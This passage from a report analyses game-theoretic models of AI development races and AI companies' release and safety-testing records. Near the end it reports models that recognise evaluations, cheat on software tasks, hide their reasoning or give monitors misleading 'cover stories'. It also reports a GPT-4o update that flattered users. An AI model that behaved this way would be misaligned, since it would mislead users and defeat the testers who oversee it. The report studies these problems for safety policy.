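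This result depends on the first firm taking all the profit from a good project. When the second firm also earns something, more disclosure can raise the firms' joint profit. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the first firm's advantage before promoting transparency. They also find that joint profit is higher when one firm discloses more than the other, because the better-informed firm can then wait longer.

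### Warnings that speed a rival up

A laboratory that warns the public about a dangerous ability in its AI model may also reveal to competitors that it has made progress. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was skilled at finding software flaws, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own programme, which had existed since February, to give trusted users access to its cyber-security tools. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes these events but notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The paper finds clearer evidence of a reaction to progress in mathematics, where OpenAI has said that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

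In Ding's model, a laboratory has proof of a hazard and can publish it or keep quiet. Publishing lets other people protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software, and shows a rival that hurrying is more dangerous than it had thought. But advanced laboratories are more likely to find such hazards, so the rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its research.

Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if a warning makes the rival speed up, so they keep quiet more often. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence that a laboratory is advanced than it would if every laboratory had to report. If the rival always sped up after a warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. Unless the reward for reporting is very large, the rival therefore speeds up after some warnings and ignores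 others.

Ding illustrates the effect of paying laboratories to issue warnings. The rewards below are in the same units as the laboratory's other gains and losses:

| Reward for a warning | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
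| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

A moderate reward for warnings helps because it leads laboratories to share warnings they would otherwise have withheld. A large reward makes an accident more likely, because the danger from a faster rival outweighs the protection the warnings provide. With no reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because the laboratory would suffer from the accident too and would keep quiet if it expected a warning to do more harm than good. This is less reassuring if a faster rival mainly endangers outsiders, whose losses the laboratory does not bear.

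The last row adds the option of reporting a hazard to defenders without the rival finding out. In the example, a confidential report provides only two-thirds as much protection as a public warning, but adding the option makes the reduction in risk more than six times as large. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially, so the rival has much less reason to speed up when it sees a public warning. This makes more laboratories of both kinds willing to report what they have found.

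## Disasters that would hit every competitor

Some disasters would harm every competitor, including those that delayed their own products. A phone that catches fire harms its owner and its maker, but not a rival that held its own phone back. But an AI system that its developer can no longer control could ruin the developer and its competitors alike. This risk should make a firm more careful, since it would suffer from any disaster it caused. Yet waiting would not protect it from a disaster caused by a rival, and some researchers have concluded that firms would keep racing however bad the disaster might be.

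### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

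Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but thinks losing is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

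s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the team takes every precaution. With two teams and μ and e both at 1, each chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. A formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, then gives each team an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution.

With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the team is now less likely to be the one whose precautions matter. More knowledge of capabilities usually raises the risk too, as these chances of disaster at e = 1 show:

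| Importance of capability (μ) | Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead of the second, so a lead of only 0.2 leaves it with a safety level of only 0.2. When each team knows just its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, so a disaster requires a weak team to win. A weak team seldom wins among five if capability matters a great deal, so in that one case five teams are slightly safer than two. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both μ and e are low. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if they are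 private.

Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a disaster at 0 and measure everything else from there, so the disaster's size affects these results only through e. If winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −D to every team, then e is 100/(100 + D) on the model's scale. For two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with μ at 0.5, the probability of a disaster is 75 per cent if it is no worse than losing (D = 0). The probability falls to 50 per cent at D = 100, and at D = 900 both teams take every precaution. A large enough shared disaster therefore deters these teams from cutting safety, because each can lower the chance of causing it. However, the model doesn't let teams decline to build the AI, so it can't be used to judge whether the threat would make them stop.

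### An argument that the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion using a model of preemption, in which two rivals decide when to deploy AGI. In its simplest form, the argument has five premises:

1. The game ends when one rival deploys.
2. That rival pays a cost I and, if the AGI is safe, gets its whole value V. The other gets nothing.
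3. The AGI is safe with probability π, whoever deploys it.
4. An unsafe AGI costs each rival D, including the one that waited.
5. A rival deploys if leading is better than following.

The payoffs are:

leader = πV − (1−π)D − I

follower = −(1−π)D

The expected cost of the disaster is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Leading is better by πV − I, whatever the value of D. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

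Let V be 100, I be 10, π be 0.5 and D be 500. The leader gets 50 − 250 − 10 = −210 and the follower gets −250, so leading is better by 40. If D is 5,000, the leader gets −2,460 and the follower gets −2,500, so leading is still better by 40.

When D is 500, leading beats following once the AGI is worth more than 20, but the leader profits only if the AGI is worth more than 520. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. The 520 figure leaves out the other rival's loss. Counting both losses, the AGI would have to be worth 1,020 for the two rivals to break even together.

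The algebra is correct, but the fifth premise leaves out the possibility that neither rival deploys. In that case both get 0, which is better than leading or following. The firm's payoffs in the example are:

| | Rival waits | Rival is about to release |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0 | −250 |
| Firm releases first | −210 | −210 |

Releasing is therefore the better choice only if the rival is likely to release. If the firm puts the probability of that at p, waiting costs it 250p on average, so it should release only if p is above 84 per cent. The size of the disaster affects this figure considerably:

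| Cost of disaster to each rival (D) | Release first | Wait while the rival releases | How sure of the rival's release a firm must be before releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −50 | 20% |
| 500 | −210 | −250 | 84% |
| 5,000 | −2,460 | −2,500 | 98% |

By this argument, a race can sustain itself. If each firm is convinced that the other will release, both will try to release first, even though both expect to lose from doing so. But if each expects the other to wait, both will wait, and a worse disaster makes that outcome more robust.

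Tan anticipates part of this objection by discussing Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their finding applies to rivals who have not started racing, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. That may be true of some races, but it depends on what rivals believe, which can change in ways that the payoffs cannot.

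In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this picture a central part of the case for racing and disputes it, arguing among other things that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the popular explanation that developers don't stop because somebody else would build the AI. In the example above, the dilemma disappears because a firm would lose 210 by releasing if its rival waited.

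Tan also contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. A country that doesn't strike survives if its enemy doesn't either, so Tan sets the value of waiting at zero. For AGI, Tan sets it at the loss from finishing second. Much of the contrast comes from assuming that the nuclear rival will hold back and the AGI rival won't. This assumption has some basis, because a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, while a country that lost an AGI race might be unable to.

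The probability of disaster matters even in Tan's comparison between leading and following, because an unsafe AGI earns its owner nothing. If π, the probability that the AGI is safe, falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the gain from leading falls from 40 to 10, and at 0.1 it is zero. Tan predicts that a limited accident would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Under Tan's formula, however, an accident could end the race if it convinced both rivals that their systems were very unlikely to be safe.

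### Firms that think they are the safer ones

A firm may also want to lead because it trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If it believes that its AGI is safe with probability π₁ and the rival's with the lower probability π₂, the disaster no longer cancels:

leader − follower = π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". In the example with D = 500, if a firm puts its own chance of safety at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5, it expects −150 from leading and −250 from following. The gap has grown from 40 to 100, of which 50 is the saviour premium. At D = 5,000, the gap is 550.

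The firm also needs to be less sure that its rival will release before it goes first. At D = 500, the threshold is 60 per cent instead of 84 per cent. As the disaster gets worse, the threshold approaches 100 per cent when the two firms are equally safe, but it never rises above 80 per cent for this firm. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore push a confident firm to release, because it believes its own release would prevent a more dangerous one. Both firms may believe this, and at least one of them must be wrong. Tan finds the same reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

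### Stopping in time

In Tan's game, neither rival can stop and let the other respond. Fudenberg and Koh allow this in *Racing to Ruin*, where two firms keep improving a technology until they choose to stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so a firm that has stopped can keep selling what it has built without adding to the risk, but a firm that is still developing endangers everyone even if it releases nothing. An AI that escaped its developer's control during training would be such a danger, and delaying the launch would not prevent it.

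A firm has a reason to keep developing as long as development raises its profits at a faster rate than the current risk of disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the risk starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half with each year of development. When two firms are level, development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 a year if its rival stands still, so they stop when the risk reaches 0.8 a year, after about three and a half years. A firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 years, because it would already have most of the market and would gain less from pulling further ahead.

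Fudenberg and Koh prove that two firms that can see each other stop will never continue past the point at which the risk starts to outweigh the gain. At that point, even a firm left alone in the race would prefer to stop. Each firm knows this about the other, so either can stop without fear that its rival will carry on. The threat of a shared disaster deters them, but perhaps not soon enough. In the example, there is a 78 per cent chance that the disaster strikes before they stop, compared with 44 per cent for the firm without an active rival.

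### Slow news and distrust

If a firm takes time to notice that its rival has stopped, each firm would rather be the second to stop. The firm that stops first loses customers in the meantime, and it remains exposed to a disaster that the other firm might cause.

In another example from the paper, disaster strikes after one year on average if development continues, so both firms would do best to stop at once. With future profits discounted at a yearly rate of 0.1, stopping would be worth ten times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing forever would be worth 1.2 times. If each firm is certain that the other is rational, an endless race can sustain itself only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. That threshold falls to about two years and four months if development is less dangerous (a yearly disaster rate of 0.6) and the firms are more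 impatient (a discount rate of 0.3).

Distrust does more damage. Suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that will never stop, and puts the chance of a rational rival at only 8 per cent. In the first example, the result depends on how quickly news travels:

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | They may stop at once or race for ever |
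| 7 months to 2.3 years | They always race for ever |
| Less than 7 months | They may stop at once, and an endless race is no longer certain |

Faster news can therefore make matters worse before it makes them better. When two firms plan to stop together, each is tempted to continue until it has seen the other stop. Slow news makes that wait long and dangerous, so stopping as planned is more attractive. Faster news shortens the wait, but if both firms wait to check, neither stops. Once news is very fast, a firm risks little by stopping first because a rational rival will soon follow. Even with instant news, the chance that two rational firms race for ever could still be as high as 30 per cent at this level of trust.

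Faster news does harm only within a narrow range of trust. In this example, if firms think there is more than about a 12 per cent chance that the rival is rational, faster news only helps. If they put the chance below about 5 per cent, they race for ever even when news is instant. These percentages are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that even a small chance of stopping together is valuable. If the yearly rate of disaster were 0.6 instead of 1, firms would race for ever, even with instant news, unless they put the chance above 13 per cent. So a more dangerous technology makes restraint easier in this model, provided that stopping removes the danger.

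Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that, once built, leaves a permanent yearly risk of disaster. Stopping development then only keeps that risk from growing. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and each year of development adds 0.1 to the yearly risk. If the risk is already 0.1, the firms stop once development raises profits at a rate below 0.5. If it is already 0.4, they continue until that rate falls below 0.2. Firms that already expect ruin have less to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call having "nothing left to lose". Tan cites a related finding by Growiec and Prettner (2025) that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing that risk.

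### Development that rivals cannot see

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and restart development. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of a firm's top development speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's technology does not get ahead of that research. Keeping level with safety research, which they call pacing, is also what Anthropic's chief executive proposed for AI in September 2026.

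Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit at a rate α = 0.5, and that a year of its rival's development lowers it at a rate β = 0.25. Let safety research move at half of full speed, and let the risk of disaster jump to a constant rate as soon as technology gets ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh find two limits for this rate:

lower limit = (1−g)(α−β) = 0.125 a year

upper limit = (1−g)α = 0.25 a year

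Between 0.125 and 0.25, the middle range described earlier, the firms may either pace or race. Below 0.125, the extra growth from racing is worth the risk. Above 0.25, a firm that is level with safety research would rather hold back for a while, even if its rival never did. If safety research moved at four-fifths of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.05 and 0.10 because racing would add less growth.

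These limits apply when each firm can see what the other has developed. But AI companies keep their newest systems internal for a while before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore change the model so that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time until deployment. In this version, profit and danger also begin only at deployment. A firm can agree to pace its development, then secretly develop at full speed and build a lead that its rival can never close by the time it finds out. The longer progress stays hidden, the larger this lead becomes.

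With the same numbers and a discount rate of 0.3, the firms can sustain pacing only if progress stays hidden for no longer than this:

| Yearly rate of disaster when ahead of safety research | Longest delay before rivals see a new model |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Pacing is impossible at any delay |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Pacing is possible at any delay |

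When the risk is only slightly above the lower limit, a few months of secrecy are enough to keep firms from holding back. A higher risk makes firms less willing to exploit a hidden lead but does not guarantee that they will pace. In this version, racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by letting outside evaluators track their internal models, so that rivals would learn sooner when a company changed speed. Their calculation may understate the case for this, because they assume that an internal model is harmless until it is deployed. If development itself could cause the disaster, a hidden model would be dangerous while rivals still believed that everyone was pacing.

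### How many firms are in the race

More firms could make restraint harder, because each has to trust more rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues described earlier, spending on safety also falls as the number of firms grows, and above a critical number they race even though each expects winning to leave it worse off.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, teaches at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. She told the school (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Her argument resembles Tan's example, where leading yields −210 and following −250, and it also depends on the other firms continuing.

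The critical number also determines whether giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources also lower the chance that AGI causes a disaster once it arrives, because firms that expect to gain from AGI put more into making it safe. When there are many firms, more resources raise that chance. Limiting access to computing power would therefore delay AGI, but could make it more dangerous in a market with few firms.

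Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues agree that more competitors usually mean more danger. But Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams know only their own capability, so a merger could reduce the danger in one kind of race and slightly increase it in another.

A single firm may also be able to slow its rivals down. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to spending more on safety becomes less of a threat to its rivals, so they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A publicly funded project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect. In Tan's model, however, a promise to wait does not stop a rival that has already decided to release, so the firm has to commit while its rivals can still change their plans.

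## How AI companies have timed their releases

AI developers' release decisions are unusually well documented, because employees talk to reporters and outside testers often publish the dates of their work. These accounts describe several hurried launches and, more recently, several that companies delayed or cancelled.

The first well-known race followed the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented one for its Bing search engine the next day. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot insulted some users, and Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. Both companies were reacting to ChatGPT and to each other, but Google mainly rushed the announcement, since it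 did not open Bard to the public until late March.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's yearly developer conference. Its staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. A representative of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that "this was just not the best way to do it". If the tests had found anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version that the team had already checked, rather than delay. It may have chosen the date with Google in mind, though none of the Post's sources said so. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which describes the safety tests, came out 12 weeks after the launch.

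### How long testing takes

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on eight sources, that OpenAI now gave some safety testers only days to examine a new model. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) links the change to OpenAI's race to keep its competitive edge. A person testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release, gave a slightly different reason, quoted by Outsource Accelerator: "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." This remark is not clear evidence of a race, because a company with no competitors would also lose sales by waiting when demand is strong.

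The tests had other weaknesses besides their length. The Decoder explains that in one demanding kind of test, experts retrain a model to find out how dangerous it could become, and that OpenAI had reported this kind of test only for older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes worked on unfinished versions. OpenAI replied that these were almost identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient.

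*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the nearest thing to a dataset of testing times. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen checked parts of it. The list covers only outside testers, including METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
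|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
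| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing periods were much shorter after mid-2024 than before, but they have not fallen steadily since. METR had about a week with two models in February 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that August. It also had at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, so the Financial Times report that testers had "days" did not apply to all of them. All the later periods were shorter than the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most such tests.

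Having too little time with a model can prevent a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. In July 2026, testers told Axios that they often had days to test a model where they once had weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several groups might also share one connection to the model, with a limit on its use.

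Giving outside testers more time does not guarantee a better test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest access any outside tester received was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. These figures come largely from the companies' own answers to a survey, and xAI did not name its testers.

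Competition could explain the drop in testing times after 2024, but over the same period developers also began releasing models more often and automated part of the testing, and many of the new models were modest improvements on ones testers already knew. To separate these causes, a researcher would need testing times for every model, including those with no published figure, and a measure of how close each developer's rivals were at the time. Hill and Stein had comparable data on protein structures, but the AI data has about a dozen usable entries and no comparison group that cares less about being first.

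The published cases are also unrepresentative. Reporters hear about a rushed test when a tester complains, and about a delay when a company announces one. An ordinary launch that slips by three weeks because a test went badly usually goes unreported. The published cases can show that hurried testing happens, but not how often or how much of it competition causes.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has more systematic data on a different question, how long models take to reach Europe after their American release. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain. Companies will evidently give up some early sales, but in these cases they were already selling the model elsewhere.

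### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group, Google explained the omission by saying the release was only "experimental". But anyone could use the model for free, and Google had said it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

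Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a promise, made at a 2024 summit, to report publicly on its models' risks. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including some by UK AISI and other outside testers.

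The report came late, but Google said it had run safety tests before the release. The outside testing is less reassuring, because the version that the Future of Life Institute lists for it is labelled "05-06", which suggests 6 May. By then, the public had been using an earlier version for six weeks.

Google claimed that the model beat its competitors by "meaningful margins", which gave it a reason to hurry and could explain why it launched before the card was ready. That does little to explain the further wait until June, because finishing the report would not have delayed a model that was already released. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. With rivals publishing so little, Google may have expected to lose few customers over a late document.

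### November 2025 and the "code red"

Three leading developers released frontier models within a week in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on the 18th, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 19th and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. OpenAI and Anthropic were already preparing to launch when Gemini 3 Pro came out, so its release did not prompt those preparations. METR had received its first version of the OpenAI model on 4 November, and UK AISI had begun testing the Anthropic model on the 13th, as miclchen records. The two companies may still have known that Gemini 3 Pro was coming and moved their release dates by a few days.

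Clusters like this also happen by chance. Zhang and colleagues counted 62 frontier models over roughly 116 weeks. If developers had picked their dates at random, about two of those weeks would have contained three or more launches.

OpenAI declared an internal "code red", reportedly to speed up GPT-5.2 in response to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Generative AI Art's *OpenAI's 'code red' release*, a newsletter that summarizes press reports. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, just over three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro. If the reports are right, Google's launch led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 earlier, but it is unclear how much earlier, or whether OpenAI shortened any tests.

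Google had already released its model, so this was not preemption. The prospect of losing a lot by waiting explains the haste better, as it does for Boeing's response to the A320neo.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI had a reasonably thorough review process when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI has described four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
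|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, and questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions of the model | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Trial with a few users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

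The experts were mostly worried about tone and style, and none of them formally flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update on the basis of the scores, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also begun to use as a reward in training. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this new reward, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A model that had learned to please people was therefore likely to do well in the trial, and a longer trial of the same kind might only have made the company more confident.

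Users had the faulty update for at most five days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, before it began the rollback, and this reduced the flattery.

OpenAI did not mention competitors when it explained its decision to release the GPT-4o update. It had issued five major updates to the model in under a year, and it did not announce this one in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. The immediate cause was a set of tests that measured the wrong things, although a competitive market may encourage frequent updates. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the only evidence is an expert's impression.

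### Models that recognise tests

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell that it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that models were cheating more and learning to recognise evaluations, which leaves testers unsure how they would behave at other times. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

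The one-firm model gives a sense of how much this matters. In its main example, a clean result from a test that catches 90 per cent of unsafe products lowers the risk from 55 to 11 per cent. Now suppose that half of all unsafe models recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The test then catches only 45 per cent of them, and the remaining risk is:

0.55 × 0.55 / (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55) = 0.40

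The firm also has less reason to run the test. In that example, testing was worthwhile only if it caught more than about 82 per cent of unsafe products, so the firm would stop testing once one unsafe model in eleven could recognise the test and pass it.

Extra weeks of testing help little if the model recognises the test every time. Testers would need more realistic tests, which can be expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking test based on undisclosed software flaws. The details of a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

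### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had strong evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. On the company's own index of general ability, Mythos scored 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than five months older. At the pace that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates for Anthropic's earlier models, that gain would have taken about a year. UK AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated network break-in from start to finish. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Anthropic's previous model.

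OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that only OpenAI had the power to decide whether the model was safe enough, though it did not call the model dangerous. SecureBio had begun testing GPT-5.5 on 2 April, five days before Anthropic's announcement, so OpenAI was already preparing to launch the model.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled Anthropic's decision as a contest between software defenders and attackers. The developer first chooses how many weeks to give the new model to defenders alone. Defenders then have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out, while attackers only have to find the flaw and write a working exploit. Each step has a weekly chance of success, which is higher with a better model. With Mythos, for example, either side has a 31 per cent chance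 of finding a given flaw in any week, compared with 22 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6.

The average time a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance of success. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these averages:

| Who has Mythos | Defenders send out a patch after | Attackers have an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Everybody | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
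| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

A public release speeds up both sides but helps attackers more, because Mythos improved most at writing exploits. If only defenders have the model, they usually finish first. They still need more time after that, since users take about nine weeks to install a patch and attackers can study the patch to discover the flaw. (The averages in the table leave out that second route to an exploit.)

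With two flaws to fix, the best head start in Landolt and colleagues' model is 24 weeks, which reduces attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week. With one flaw, the best head start is typically 12 weeks. The researchers also randomly varied their estimates of the AI models' abilities, and the best head start for Mythos was longer than zero in 95 per cent of cases.

Those estimates are fairly uncertain because they come from five imaginary security experts, all played by GPT-5.1, who turned benchmark results into weekly chances. The length of the head start also depends on how much the developer loses by waiting, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure. They set this loss at 0.05 a week, in units where one week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw does damage of 1. The developer therefore loses only 1.2 by waiting 24 weeks, slightly more than the damage from one week of such attacks.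 A higher weekly loss makes the best head start shorter.

The model is more useful for judging Anthropic's decision than for explaining it, because it assumes that the developer cares as much about damage to defenders as about its own losses from delay. A developer that cared only about its own losses would release to everyone at once.

Landolt and colleagues also leave out competition between developers. If a rival publishes an equally capable model nine weeks into a 24-week head start, attackers can use that model, and the remaining 15 weeks give no protection. A leak could have the same effect, and Transformer mentions one involving Mythos in April.

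Anthropic's actual head start lasted nine weeks, until it released Claude Fable 5, a version of the model with safeguards against hacking, to the general public on 9 June. That is much shorter than 24 weeks, but the two periods are only roughly comparable because the safeguards were supposed to keep the most dangerous abilities from attackers.

### Other launches that companies held back

Several other models reached the public late, or not at all:

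| Model | Who intervened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | OpenAI | Postponed for more safety tests and released in August |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government | Withdrawn after three days and restored on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | US government | Limited to selected partners for 13 days |
| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI | Slowed because of its hacking ability |
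| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Cancelled shortly before launch |

OpenAI's 2025 delay of its open-source model fits the theory that firms test more when they cannot undo a release. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman stressed that the company could not take back the model's weights once it had published them.

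Government pressure explains the two cases in June 2026. After Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the government barred non-Americans from using the model. Anthropic could not tell users apart by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its public release and within hours found methods that broke the model's safeguards against hacking in general. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, OpenAI says it fixed the problem before launching the model on 9 July. SpaceXAI and Meta released new models the same week.

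In August, OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused some of its work on models, while Anthropic insisted that its own precautions were strong enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might now release models on different schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI accepted a delay that its closest rival had declined to match, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every firm releases models because the others will.

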